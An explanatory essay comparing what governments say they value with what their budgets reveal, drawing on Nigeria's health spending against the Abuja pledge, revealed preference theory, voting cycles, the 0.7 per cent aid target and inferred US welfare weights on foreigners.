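# What a Society Says It Values and What Its Spending and Actions Show

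## Two kinds of evidence about what a society values

Governments and citizens say what they value in speeches, treaties, manifestos and survey answers, and they also act on their values when they tax, spend, vote and buy. Economists call what a person or body says it wants a *stated preference*, and the ranking of options that would explain its actual choices a *revealed preference*. Both are evidence about values, but they often conflict, and inferring values from either one requires assumptions.

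Nigeria shows how the two kinds of evidence can disagree. In April 2001, African heads of state met in Abuja and adopted the African Union's *Abuja Declaration on HIV/AIDS, Tuberculosis and other related infectious diseases*. They declared that containing infectious disease "should constitute our top priority for the first quarter of the 21st Century", and pledged to set a target of giving at least 15 per cent of their annual budgets to health. For 2026, after that quarter-century had ended, the *Federal Government Approved Budget Analysis 2026* (2026) by BudgIT, a Nigerian civic group that makes public accounts readable, puts health at 3.55 trillion naira out of 68.32 trillion, or 5.20 per cent. In the previous four budgets, the share ranged from 4.76 to 5.33 per cent. Nigeria has never met the target, according to Premium Times' *2026 Proposed Budget*. Yet Ezigbo's *Pate* (2026) reports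 that in November 2026 the health minister, Muhammad Ali Pate, told a review meeting that President Bola Tinubu had placed health among the principal priorities of his programme.

What Nigeria's leaders said and what they did are questions of fact. How much Nigeria ought to spend on health is a normative question, meaning that it concerns what should happen, and a gap between words and money does not answer it. The budget may be too small, or the leaders may have promised too much in 2001, since 15 percent is a round number and the declaration gives no derivation of it. Even a perfect record of people's choices would not settle the normative question because, as the economist Amartya Sen objected, people do not always choose what serves their own welfare.

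Some of the gap comes from the word "priority". A president can list health, defence and roads as principal priorities and approve of them all without taking money from any of them. Priority, as distinct from approval, is how much of one good an actor will give up for another. By that measure, the 15 per cent pledge was more informative than the phrase "top priority", because every point of a budget share has to come out of something else. In the 2026 budget, raising the share from 5.20 to 15 per cent would take about 6.7 trillion naira, nearly as much as the whole infrastructure allocation of 6.84 trillion. For Nigeria to honour the pledge this year without more borrowing or new revenue, it would have to cut roughly that amount from other spending.

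### Samuelson's test

Paul Samuelson, an American economist, formalized the idea of inferring values from choices in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by utility, an inner satisfaction that nobody could observe, and critics such as Lionel Robbins had attacked the concept as a matter of introspection. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is the weak axiom of revealed preference falsifiable* presents Samuelson's project as a reply that sought to derive the main results of demand theory from buyers' observable behavior.

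If a buyer chooses bundle x when she could have afforded bundle y, she reveals that she prefers x to y. She should then never choose y when she can afford x. Economists call this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe it as a test of the simplest form of the hypothesis that people maximise utility.

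A hypothetical government shows how a buyer can fail the consistency test. In the first year, a clinic costs 1 and a patrol boat costs 2. The government buys 2 clinics and 4 boats for 10. It could have bought 4 clinics and 2 boats for 8, so it has revealed a preference for the bundle with more boats. In the second year, the prices swap. The government now buys 4 clinics and 2 boats, again for 10, although the old bundle would have cost only 8. No fixed ranking in which more of a good is always better can explain both purchases. The test detects this inconsistency but doesn't identify its cause, which could be a change of mind, a mistake, or an election that put different people in charge.

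Two choices can be consistent while a longer chain is not, as when a buyer chooses x over y, y over z, and then z over x. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker extended the prohibition on inconsistent choices to chains of any length. In 1967, Sydney Afriat took up the realistic case, where the observer has only a finite list of prices and purchases. If p·x is the cost of bundle x at prices p, a buyer who takes x at those prices reveals it preferred to every y with p·y ≤ p·x, and strictly preferred if p·y < p·x. Afriat's theorem, as stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), is that some well-behaved utility function, on which more is better, fits the whole list if and only if the list contains no loop of these preferences that includes a strict one.

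Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without the assumption that more is better, the theory rules out nothing, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases. So even the purest version of the method, meant to rely on behaviour alone, needs an assumption about what the buyer wants before behaviour can count as evidence against anything. Which assumptions to add is disputed. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that revealed preference is a broad programme with sharply differing versions, and that calling it a single theory obscures this.

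Passing the test is also weaker evidence of a government's values than it looks. A government that gave each sector the same percentage of its money every year would pass at any prices, because maximising a standard utility function (the sum of the logarithms of the quantities, each weighted by its budget share) produces exactly that behaviour. A clerk with no view about health could produce the same result by copying last year's percentages into this year's spreadsheet, yet an analyst could still report that the government puts a weight of 0.05 on health. Nigeria's health share has hardly moved in five years, which could reflect a settled ranking or habit.

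### What lies behind an action

An action reflects at least four things: the actor's values, its beliefs about what the action will bring about, the constraints on what it could have done, and the procedure that combined many people's wishes into one decision. Inferring the values requires knowing or assuming the other three. *U.S. Foreign Economic Aid in 2008* (2007), a post from the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, says that a budget reveals more about a government's priorities than anything else it publishes. This common view is a reasonable starting point, but it misleads readers who treat the budget as a direct record of values.

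The same post contains a case where beliefs mattered. The Millennium Challenge Corporation is an American aid agency that funds poor countries which meet set standards of governance. President George W. Bush had promised it 5 billion dollars a year by 2006. His 2008 budget asked for 3 billion, and Congress had been approving less than he requested. According to the post, the likely reason was that the agency had spent only about 2 per cent of the 3 billion dollars it had already committed. The smaller sums therefore don't show that Congress cared less about poor countries than the President did, since a legislator who wanted very much to help could still decline to add money while so much remained unspent.

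Something similar may be true in Nigeria, where the 36 states run their own health budgets. allAfrica's *Nigeria*, an analysis of how the states release that money, reports that in 2025 they spent 592 billion naira on health infrastructure, 523 billion on health governance, and 56 billion on the essential package of health services. Anyone who has seen those figures could care a great deal about sick people and still doubt that additional health spending would reach them.

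Constraints are easier to quantify. Debt service takes 15.81 trillion naira of the 2026 federal budget, which is 23 per cent of spending and, by BudgIT's estimate, nearly 45 per cent of projected revenue. The government cannot move that money to hospitals without defaulting. Excluding it from the total raises health's share from 5.2 to about 6.8 per cent, so debt explains only a small part of the gap to 15 per cent. Revenue is the other constraint. In *2026 BUDGET*, his speech presenting the bill, Tinubu (2025) said that the government had collected 61 per cent of its 2025 revenue target by the third quarter.

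Procedure also affects what a government spends. In Nigeria, the President proposes the budget, the National Assembly approves it, and officials may or may not then release the cash. In 2024 the health sector received 65.4 billion of the 434.8 billion naira approved for its capital projects, about 15 per cent, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Budget office uncovers 10-year capital funding gap in Nigeria's health sector*. In 2025 it received 36 million of 218 billion, less than one part in five thousand. Low revenue alone cannot explain this, because total federal spending had reached 60 per cent of its target by the third quarter. Officials paid for other things first. They may have ranked clinics low, or they may have followed a payment order in which salaries and creditors come before all building work. To find out which, an observer would have to look at what other ministries' capital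 projects received.

The most telling Nigerian evidence comes from a case where the usual excuse is missing. During 2025 Edo State cut its health budget from 83.7 to 47.9 billion naira while it raised its overall budget by 18 per cent, allAfrica found. An empty treasury does not explain a cut to one line in a year when the total went up. Katsina State went the other way and doubled its health budget from 39.7 to 79.5 billion. Comparisons of this sort, where the constraint loosens and one can watch where the extra money goes, say more about priorities than any single year's share. (Edo's cut had a side effect on the record, too. The state had spent 46.9 per cent of its original health budget, and against the reduced one it could report 81.9 per cent.)

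### What lies behind a statement

Statements need to be interpreted the same way, because what someone says reflects their values, what they know, the wording of the question or text in front of them, and their audience.

Knowledge matters most obviously in surveys, since a citizen who says the government spends too little on health is answering partly from a guess about what it spends now. It also matters for heads of state. Those who signed the Abuja pledge did so while doubting their own means, writing that Africa could not find the huge sums required "from its weak resource base".

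The leaders promised "to set a target of allocating" 15 per cent to "the improvement of the health sector", which is weaker than promising to spend it. They set no date, and "the improvement of the health sector" has no fixed boundary, so the comparison with spending depends on what is counted. The 5.20 per cent covers the health sector broadly, while the health ministry alone gets 3.67 per cent, as allAfrica's *Nigeria's Health Sovereignty Begins With Funding and Accountability* reports. The declaration's "top priority" was controlling infectious disease, which is narrower than health, so a government could in principle keep that promise and miss the 15 per cent target.

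The declaration's text shows that it was written with donor countries in mind. It asks them for money and urges them to fulfil "the yet to be met target" of 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, another pledge with a long record of shortfall. It renews a mandate to three presidents to seek the total cancellation of Africa's foreign debt, and promises a massive turnout of heads of state at a United Nations session on AIDS two months later. Leaders about to ask others for billions had good reason to show that they would put in money of their own. Their pledge may still have been sincere, but they might well have picked a different number in a paper for their own finance ministries.

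Statements also differ in the penalty for breaking them. In December 2025 Nigeria signed a health agreement with the United States that committed it to giving health at least 6 per cent of its budgets. Emmanuel Alhassan, a professor of organisational psychology, said in The Guardian Nigeria's *Experts flay N2.48 trillion health budget, seek increased allocation* that the Abuja Declaration carried no penalty, while a failure to reach 6 per cent could put 2.1 billion dollars of American funding at risk. The new commitment is also worded more tightly. allAfrica gives it as 6 per cent of *executed* budgets, which means money spent and not merely voted. A promise backed by a penalty is better evidence of what a government will do, but it is less clear that it is better evidence of what the government values, because a government that cared only about the funding would sign too.

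### Allowing for error

Samuelson's test is all or nothing: one reversal and the buyer fails. Real choosers slip, get distracted, and decide differently on different days. A more forgiving assumption is that better options get chosen more often, though not always. The usual form of this noisy choice rule is

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value),

where the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is a number for how reliably the chooser picks what it values more. With two options, the chance of picking the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in value between them. For a gap of 1, the chooser takes the better option 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss and carries no information about values. As β grows without limit the rule turns back into strict maximisation.

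Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give one way to derive the noisy choice rule in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, and they call revealed preference theory similar in spirit to it. Their agent maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them over the options. For a one-off decision, their first theorem reduces to: value of an option = λ × log P(option) + a constant. Solving for P gives the noisy choice rule, with β = 1/λ. In this derivation, the agent makes no errors but likes variety. The formula is the same whether the scatter in choices comes from mistakes or from a taste for variety, so choice frequencies alone cannot show which explanation is right.

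Choices also cannot separate β, which measures how carefully someone chooses, from the gap in value that person sees between the options. Someone who takes the better option 73 per cent of the time may care a lot and choose carelessly (a gap of 1 and β = 1), or care less and choose carefully (a gap of one third and β = 3).

Repeated choices are stronger evidence of what a government values when each is made independently. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that a government chooses each year between a high and a low health share, that it values the high one more by a gap of 1, and that β = 1. Under the rule, it would choose the low share by mistake in 27 per cent of years. If each year's choice were independent, it would make that mistake five years running about once in 700 tries, and Nigeria's five low shares would be strong evidence that they were not slips. But officials who start each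 budget from the last one will carry a single error forward until someone revisits it, so five budgets may amount to little more than one decision.

### Why a society is not one chooser

The discussion so far has treated the government as if it were a single shopper. Demuynck and Hjertstrand report that even household purchases are frequently inconsistent with a single-agent model, and that economists have moved to models in which household members with their own preferences bargain with each other.

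In Nigeria, the bodies that decide health spending are at least easy to list. In February 2026, *2026 Appropriation Bill* (Ezigbo, 2026) named nine states whose budget bills gave health 15 per cent or more, while the federal government proposed about 4.2 per cent that year. By November, allAfrica counted three states with such allocations, and only Abia was on both lists. By September, those three had implemented between 10 and 26 per cent of their health budgets. Kano was the only state where health made up more than 15 per cent of actual spending in the first half of the year. Each figure records the decision of a different body at a different stage, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one ranking of what Nigerians value.

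The trouble can arise even within a single assembly, rather than between separate offices, and even when every member is consistent. Suppose three blocs of equal size must decide whether to spend a sum of money on aid (A), defence (D) or health (H). The first bloc ranks them A > D > H, the second D > H > A, and the third H > A > D.

In pairwise votes, aid beats defence with the support of the first and third blocs, defence beats health with the first and second, and health beats aid with the second and third. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle. No pair is ever reversed, so the assembly passes Samuelson's two-option test, but the cycle makes it fail Houthakker's test, which covers longer chains of choices. Each member would pass both tests.

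Assemblies commonly get out of such a loop by voting on two options first, then putting the winner against the remaining one. If every bloc votes for what it prefers at each stage, the order of voting decides the result.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against D | A | A against H | Health |
| D against H | D | D against A | Aid |
| H against A | H | H against D | Defence |

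The values are identical in every row, yet whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three outcomes, so the budget reflects the agenda as well as the values. An outsider who sees only that the money went to health, and concludes that this society puts health first, misses the majority that preferred defence to health. An outsider who also knows the order of votes can tell that majorities prefer aid to defence and health to aid, because aid beat defence and then lost to health. The outsider still has no evidence of how defence compares with health, because nobody voted on that pair.

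## The 0.7 per cent aid target and what donors spent

In 1970 the United Nations first asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, the target that African leaders invoked at Abuja. Most rich countries accepted the target, but most have never reached it. The aid record is much longer than Nigeria's record on its health pledge, and lack of money is a weaker excuse for the donors because they are rich.

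The target applies to official development assistance (ODA), which is government aid to developing countries that meets the Development Assistance Committee's definition. The committee (DAC) is a group of 34 donor governments at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Donors measure their aid as a share of gross national income (GNI), the yearly income of a country's residents.

### Where the number came from

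In 1958 the World Council of Churches proposed that rich countries send at least 1 per cent of their income to poor ones. In *Ghost of 0.7%* (2005), a critical history of the target, Clemens and Moss suspect that the Council picked 1 per cent because it was a round number and about double the flow of the mid-1950s.

Economists then reached nearly the same number by assuming that growth depends on capital. Suppose 4 dollars of capital yield 1 dollar of output a year. A country that produces 100 million dollars of output a year then has 400 million dollars of capital, and to grow by 5 per cent it must add 20 million. If its residents save 15 million, the other 5 million has to come from abroad. With this method, economists estimated that the developing world as a whole needed roughly 10 billion dollars of foreign capital a year, about 1 per cent of rich countries' income in 1961.

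The 1 per cent target included private investment, which governments cannot control, as OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target* points out, so attention moved to official flows. Work by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen led to a proposal of 0.75 per cent. In 1969 the Pearson Commission, a panel under the former Canadian prime minister Lester Pearson, recommended 0.70 per cent by 1975, or 1980 at the latest. Sartaj Aziz, a member of its staff, told Clemens and Moss that those involved had debated 0.70 against 0.75 and chosen the lower figure as "simple, attainable and adequate". France had given 0.72 per cent in 1968, so the goal did not look unrealistic.

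Clemens and Moss reran the old calculation with figures for 2003. Poor countries were saving more by then and rich countries had grown much richer, so the method gave an aid target of 0.01 per cent of rich countries' income for the poorest countries and a negative number for developing countries as a whole. They take the result to show that the method was never any good, and do not propose 0.01 per cent as the right amount. If they are right, a government could care about poor countries and still see no reason to give exactly 0.7 per cent, but that does not explain why governments went on endorsing the number.

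### What donors agreed to

The UN General Assembly made the figure an international target on 24 October 1970, when it adopted Resolution 2626, the *International Development Strategy for the Second United Nations Development Decade*. Under paragraph 43, each economically advanced country "will progressively increase" its aid and "exert its best efforts" to reach 0.7 per cent by the middle of the decade. Governments therefore committed to increase aid by an unspecified amount, but only to try to reach 0.7 per cent.

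Later texts used similarly cautious wording. In 1980 the General Assembly called for aid to surpass the target "where possible". Delegates at a 2002 conference in Monterrey, attended by 50 heads of state or government, urged countries that had not reached the target to make "concrete efforts" toward it. Clemens and Moss conclude that before 2005 no rich country had promised in these forums to give 0.7 per cent, although campaigners routinely described the target as a broken promise.

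Two donors did not accept the target. Switzerland, which joined the United Nations only in 2002, never adopted it, and the United States said it did not subscribe to specific targets or timetables. Declassified memos show that President Nixon's advisers debated the matter. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, decided that the United States would avoid any pledge but try not to make the targets less useful to other donors.

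In 2005, Britain, France, Finland, Ireland, Belgium and Spain made a firmer commitment. Each promised to reach 0.7 per cent by 2015, without the qualifier "best efforts". A year before the deadline, five donors were above 0.7 per cent, according to Global Issues' *Development Aid Flows to Poorest Countries Still Falling* (2015), but Britain was the only one of these six countries to have reached it. The 2008 financial crisis may excuse some of the other countries that made the promise, though Britain went through it too.

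The latest restatement is the Sevilla Commitment, which the UN General Assembly adopted in August 2025 by 158 votes to 2. It refers to "the long-standing commitment by most developed countries to achieve" the target. The "best efforts" of 1970 had become a commitment, and the text says "most" because some countries never agreed to it. The United States had rejected the text and withdrawn from the talks that June, as PBS's *U.S. skips global UN financing for development conference* reported. In the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript, the American delegate calls for a vote and objects to new UN costs and to the passages on debt and trade, but does not mention the aid target.

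### What donors spent

According to Aziz, aid was 0.54 per cent of donors' income in 1961, before anyone had set the target. Development Initiatives' *0.7% aid target* puts the donor average since then at no more than 0.4 per cent. The average was around a third of 1 per cent in the 1970s and 1980s, fell to 0.22 per cent by the end of the 1990s, and was about 0.3 per cent through most of the 2010s.

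A few countries have met the resolution's target. According to Devex's *The 0.7 percent club*, Sweden reached 0.7 per cent in 1974, the Netherlands in 1975, Norway in 1976, Denmark in 1978 and Luxembourg in 2000, while Finland reached it once, in 1991. Britain first reached it in 2013 and Germany in 2016. The Netherlands, Britain and Germany have since fallen below 0.7 per cent.

The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that donors gave 174.3 billion dollars in 2025, or 0.26 per cent of their combined income, down from 215.1 billion and 0.34 per cent the year before. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1 per cent, the largest fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent and accounted for three quarters of the total decline, though 26 of the 34 donors gave less. Four exceeded the target: Norway (1.03 per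 cent), Luxembourg (0.99), Sweden (0.85) and Denmark (0.72). Donors together would have had to give roughly 470 billion dollars to reach 0.7 per cent.

Accounts of the fall differ partly because the OECD publishes two measures. The headline measure counts only the gift portion of a loan, which is what the borrower saves compared with ordinary terms. The older cash measure counts the whole loan when the donor pays it out and subtracts the principal as the borrower repays it. On the cash measure, aid fell by 23.3 per cent in 2025 and stood at 0.25 per cent of income.

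The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026), published in June and based on the cash measure, forecasts that aid will fall a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, to 0.23 per cent of income, and reach 0.21 per cent by 2028. Sixteen donors plan cuts totalling 12 billion dollars, while seventeen plan increases totalling 0.7 billion. The forecast may be too optimistic, because the OECD assumed that donors who had published no plans would keep aid at its 2025 share of income.

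Donor economies grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025, so falling incomes do not explain these cuts. Edo State also cut its health budget while the total available was growing. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, donor economies shrank by 4.1 per cent, but aid rose by 4 per cent. The OECD calculates that aid would rise by 1.4 per cent in 2026 if every donor gave the same share of its income as in 2025.

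### Britain's choice between aid and defence

Britain shows the trade-off most clearly, because its prime minister announced it explicitly. A 2015 Act requires the minister to meet the 0.7 per cent target every year, but a minister who misses it need only explain why to Parliament. The government lowered aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021, citing the economic damage of the pandemic. In early 2025, Keir Starmer announced a cut to 0.3 per cent by 2027 to "fully fund our increased investment in defence", as quoted in the House of Commons' *UK to reduce aid to 0.3% of gross national income from 2027*. *UK aid spending to 2029*, by the aid spending watchdog ICAI, puts the fall between 2023 and 2027-28 at about 6.5 billion pounds, or 42 per cent.

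It is usually hard to tell a government's priorities from its budget because nobody says which cut paid for which increase. Starmer, however, said that the aid cut would pay for the increase in defence spending. His government preferred spending an extra 0.2 per cent of national income on defence to spending it on aid. It also preferred cutting aid to raising taxes or cutting another department's budget by the same amount, and this second preference may be more informative.

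Aid cuts cannot pay for much more of the rise in defence spending, however. Britain aims to raise defence spending from 2.6 per cent of GDP in 2027 to 3 per cent in the next Parliament, and the extra 0.4 points or more would exceed the entire aid budget that will be left. Tian (2026), in *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance*, a paper written with Xiao Liang for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that in both Germany and Britain the savings from aid are small beside the planned military increases. These figures suggest that the government needed a great deal of money for defence and was more willing to cut aid than any other budget, though ministers may believe that defence forced the cut.

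Comparing the totals is less informative. World military spending reached 2.9 trillion dollars in 2025, or 2.5 per cent of world output, according to SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026). That is more than sixteen times the aid figure, though the military total covers every country and the aid total only 34 donors. Even a ratio for the same countries would not show how much more a government values defence, just as a household can spend more on rent than on medicine without caring more about its flat than its health.

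SIPRI also estimates that the need for aid could reach 326 billion dollars in 2028, leaving a gap of 179 billion, and calls meeting it "affordable". Tian derives this estimate of need from how donors responded to wars, disasters and poverty in the past. A shortfall against that benchmark means donors have become less generous than they used to be in similar circumstances, but it does not measure what poor countries require.

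### What the total leaves out

The percentage also doesn't show what the money was for. Donors may count as aid the cost of housing and feeding refugees in the donor country for the first twelve months after they arrive. In 2025 these costs came to 23 billion dollars, 13.2 per cent of all aid. Without them, the donor average falls from 0.26 to about 0.23 per cent of income. When Germany first reached the target in 2016, they made up roughly a quarter of its aid.

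Under this rule, a donor can help more foreigners while sending less money abroad. ICAI's *Management of the official development assistance spending target* reports that growing costs for refugees and asylum seekers in Britain sharply reduced the aid available for spending overseas. Sheltering a refugee in Britain helps someone in need, so it is some evidence of concern for foreigners. But it is weak evidence of concern for people in poor countries, since the government owes legal duties to whoever arrives.

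In 2025 Ukraine received 44.9 billion dollars in aid, including money from European Union institutions. The least developed countries, a UN category covering several dozen of the world's poorest countries and more than a billion people, together received 28.1 billion. Part of this gap is an effect of the accounting. The figures are on the cash measure, and 20.4 billion of Ukraine's total came as EU loans under an initiative of the G7, a group of large rich economies. The OECD puts the gift portion of those loans at 2.4 billion. Counting only that portion of the loans, Ukraine still received about 27 billion, slightly less than the total for the least developed countries, which itself includes some loans.

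Strategic motives of this kind are much older than the war in Ukraine. In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), Alberto Alesina and David Dollar compared the aid countries received from 1970 to 1994 with their income, policies, colonial history and record of voting with each donor at the United Nations. They found that political and strategic considerations influenced who received aid as much as need and good policy did. The United States sent about a third of its aid to Egypt and Israel, France favoured its former colonies, and Japan gave more to countries that voted with it. The Nordic donors, which have the best record on the 0.7 per cent target, also responded more to poverty.

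The weakness of this design is that former colonies and allies may differ from other countries in ways the data don't capture. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker avoided this problem by comparing the same countries on and off the council, where ten of the fifteen seats rotate in two-year terms. During a term, American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent and aid from UN agencies by 8 per cent. The increase was larger in years when the council was dealing with major events, and it disappeared after the country left. A country's poverty does not rise and fall with council terms, so the extra money almost certainly bought influence. The study does not show what motivated the aid the country would have received anyway.

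The composition of aid can mislead in the other direction too. The OECD projects that aid for health will fall by 29 to 46 per cent between 2024 and 2026, and aid for malaria control by up to 59.6 per cent. It calculated these figures by applying each donor's 2024 sector shares to its new, smaller total, so they do not yet show whether donors have turned against health or which programmes they chose to protect. Health falls furthest in the projection because the donors making the biggest cuts, above all the United States, used to spend heavily on it.

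### Four ways to read the gap

The explanation that donors never meant to meet the target is hard to reconcile with the countries that met it and kept to it for decades, and it does not apply to the United States, which rejected the target at the start. Britain is the strongest evidence of insincerity, since it voted for the Sevilla text about six months after announcing its cut to 0.3 per cent. Yet the text also covers tax, debt and trade, and a government can support a long document while disliking one clause.

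Another possibility is that 0.7 per cent was an aspiration, as the words "best efforts" suggest. This fits the 1970 text well, but an aspiration with any force should raise spending towards the target over time. This happened in Scandinavia and, for a while, in Britain. The donor average is lower now than when the Pearson Commission reported, and it is hard to see what efforts most other donors made. The promises of 2005 had dates attached, so they were not aspirations, and five of the six governments missed them.

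Ministers usually point to competing claims. The OECD lists pressure on budgets, geopolitical tension and demands for defence among the reasons for the present cuts. That explanation is plausible for 2025 but much less so for the early 1990s, when the Cold War had ended and shrinking military budgets left more room for aid. Donors still cut aid from 1992 to 1995, the only earlier run of three yearly declines on record. Those cuts make more sense if part of the aid had been a tool of the Cold War, as Alesina and Dollar's findings would suggest.

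Of the possible explanations for low aid spending, free-riding most complicates inferring values from spending. Suppose there are three equal donors, and each values a dollar of aid at 50 cents, whoever pays for it. None will give alone, since it would pay a dollar for 50 cents' worth of benefit. But if all three give a dollar, each gets $1.50 worth of benefit. Each would sincerely welcome a joint target, yet would do better still by letting the other two pay. If all three gave nothing, an observer could conclude only that each values a dollar of aid at less than a dollar, not that it places no value on aid.

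American officials reasoned similarly in 1970, when a memo to Nixon that Clemens and Moss quote warned that failure to endorse a target "may be used as a justification for less support by other donors". The American withdrawal of 2025 offers a rough test of what other donors do when the largest one stops paying. For Ukraine, where American aid fell by 91 per cent, 23 donors increased their own aid and the EU institutions raised theirs by 65 per cent. This is what one would expect if those donors had been relying on American money. Other donors did not make up for the lost American aid to the least developed countries, and total aid to those countries fell by 22 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because some of the European increases for Ukraine were probably being prepared before the American cut. But it suggests that European governments were willing to pay for Ukraine themselves and,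 at least in that first year, were not willing to do the same for the poorest countries.

### Changing the statement

A government can also close the gap by lowering its stated target. Britain has only partly done this. Labour's manifesto promised to restore 0.7 per cent "as soon as fiscal circumstances allow", and Cooper (2026), in *Official Development Assistance Programme Allocations 2026 to 2029*, repeated the promise as foreign secretary in almost the same words. She added that the commitment to development was "as important as ever". The development minister, Jenny Chapman, has been blunter, calling the lower level the "new normal" and speaking of a "0.3 world", according to Prospect's *Foreign aid in numbers*. If Chapman's description is accurate, 0.7 per cent no longer guides British budgets and remains only as a conditional promise, and the government itself decides when the condition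 is met.

American statements about aid changed more at home than abroad. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that paused foreign development aid and described the aid bureaucracy as out of line with American interests. The budget that followed was consistent with that statement. Seven months after the order, the American delegate said at the United Nations that the country's commitment to international cooperation and long-term economic development "remains steadfast".

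The gap between what a country promises and what it gives is a poor measure of its generosity. The United States has never promised a set share of its income as aid, and in 2025 it gave about 0.1 per cent. Britain looks worse by this measure because it fell short of its own promise, yet it gave 0.43 per cent, its lowest in nearly two decades according to Nation.Cymru's *Minister declines to commit to maintaining slashed level of aid spending*.

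## What the US aid budget implies about the value of a foreigner

Economists can also judge an aid budget without comparing it with a pledge. They use the inverse-optimum method, which assumes that the government chose the best policy by its own values and works backwards to find those values. The result is an implied weight, which is how much a gain to one person must count relative to an equal gain to another. Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002), in *Why World Redistribution Fails*, applied the method to American aid and calculated that the budget was consistent with valuing an Ethiopian's well-being at 1/2000 of an American's, although this figure depends much less on the aid budget than it seems to.

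The paper starts from a public argument between the singer Bono and the US Treasury Secretary, Paul O'Neill, who toured Africa together in May 2002 and disagreed at each stop. Bono thought rich countries were holding back money that Africa needed, while O'Neill thought much of what they had already sent had been lost to waste and corruption. Another possible reason for low aid comes from public finance. Taxing the rich to pay the poor gives both less reason to work, so even an impartial planner would stop well short of equal incomes. The paper has to work out how much this third reason explains before it can assess either man's view.

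### A tax for the whole world

Their model covers 118 countries with about 93 per cent of the world's people. Everyone in it decides how much to work. A government taxes all income at one flat rate and gives every resident the same cash payment, and it sets the two to maximise

W = Σ U^(1−v) / (1−v),

where U is a person's utility and v is the government's aversion to inequality. At v = 0 the government cares only about the sum of utilities. The higher v is, the more a gain to a badly off person counts against an equal gain to a well-off one. The authors use v = 2 as their central case.

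In one simulation, each country sets its own tax, and the average rate is 41 per cent. These taxes redistribute a lot within countries but barely reduce global inequality. The global Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone consumes the same to 1 when one person consumes everything, falls from 0.695 without the taxes to 0.689 with them. Most of the world's inequality is between countries, and no country has both the world's richest and poorest people as citizens.

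In the other simulation, a single planner taxes the whole world and ignores borders. The planner takes 62 per cent of everyone's income and pays each person $3,112 a year, more than the actual income per head in 73 of the countries. The Gini coefficient drops to 0.25. But people work less than half as much on average, the share who choose not to work rises from 2 to 15 per cent, and residents of the 25 richest countries end up worse off. The planner still judges the policy worthwhile. The average American hands over $16,432 a year and the average Indian receives $2,666.

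The United States actually gave $33 per American in aid in 1998, or 0.10 per cent of national income, the lowest share among 21 donors. The planner's calculation already allows for people working less, so the authors conclude that reduced work cannot explain why aid is so small. The remaining explanations are Bono's and O'Neill's.

### Working back to the weight

Let λ stand for the social value of one more dollar of public money in a country, as that country's government would judge it. In the model, λ is the multiplier on the government's budget constraint and equals the average social value of extra income across the country's people. If the United States, country i, spends a dollar at home, it gains λ_i.

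Suppose it sends the dollar to country j instead. A share a_j goes to waste. The authors have corrupt politicians pocket it, and give those politicians' welfare no weight. The remaining 1 − a_j gets through and produces welfare worth (1 − a_j)λ_j by country j's reckoning. The United States counts that welfare at b_j, its weight on a person there relative to an American, so the dollar is worth (1 − a_j)b_jλ_j to it. If this is more than λ_i, the United States should send more. As it does so, people in country j get richer and people at home get poorer, which lowers λ_j and raises λ_i. It should stop where the two uses of a dollar are equally good:

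λ_i = (1 − a_j) b_j λ_j, or equivalently (1 − a_j) b_j = λ_i / λ_j.

The λ's come from the model. If a dollar does 100 times as much good in country j as in the United States, the left-hand side must be 1/100. Kopczuk and colleagues then adjust the result for differences in the cost of living. For v = 2, they get the following results.

| Country | Mean consumption per head, dollars | Implied US weight |
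|---|---|---|
| United States | 30,636 | 1 |
| France | 23,474 | 0.82 |
| Poland | 3,963 | 0.08 |
| Peru | 2,391 | 0.034 |
| India | 449 | 0.0035 |
| Ethiopia | 100 | 0.0005 |

The weights fall as countries get poorer, and the authors say this is true by construction. The calculation does not use the amount of US aid each country receives. Ethiopians get the lowest weight because they are the poorest people in the data, and they would still get it if the United States gave them half its aid budget.

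The top of the table is odd for a related reason. A dollar of aid and a dollar spent at home need to be equally good only where a donor gives aid. If a country gets none, an observer can infer only that a dollar sent there would be worth no more than a dollar at home. The United States gives no aid to France, so France's 0.82 is an upper limit on its weight. Luxembourg's weight in the full results is 2.09, which means only that the United States would have to care about a Luxembourger more than twice as much as an American before it sent Luxembourg money.

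The reported average value that the United States places on a foreigner is 0.16 of an American. Weighting the country figures by population gives that number only if Americans themselves are included, each at a weight of 1. Without them, the average is about 0.12, and almost nine tenths of that comes from two dozen rich countries such as Japan and Germany, most of which get no American aid. The figures for India and Ethiopia are more informative about aid than the average.

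### Indifference or expected waste

The calculation recovers only the product (1 − a)b, which is 0.0005 for Ethiopia. If the United States expects every dollar to arrive, its weight on an Ethiopian is 0.0005. If it expects half to arrive, the weight is 0.001, and if it expects 5 per cent to arrive, 0.01. A government that valued Ethiopians as much as Americans would still choose this budget if it believed that only 50 cents of every $1,000 reached them. More years of budget data wouldn't separate a from b, because the budget depends on them only through this product. This is an example of a general problem in inferring values from behaviour.

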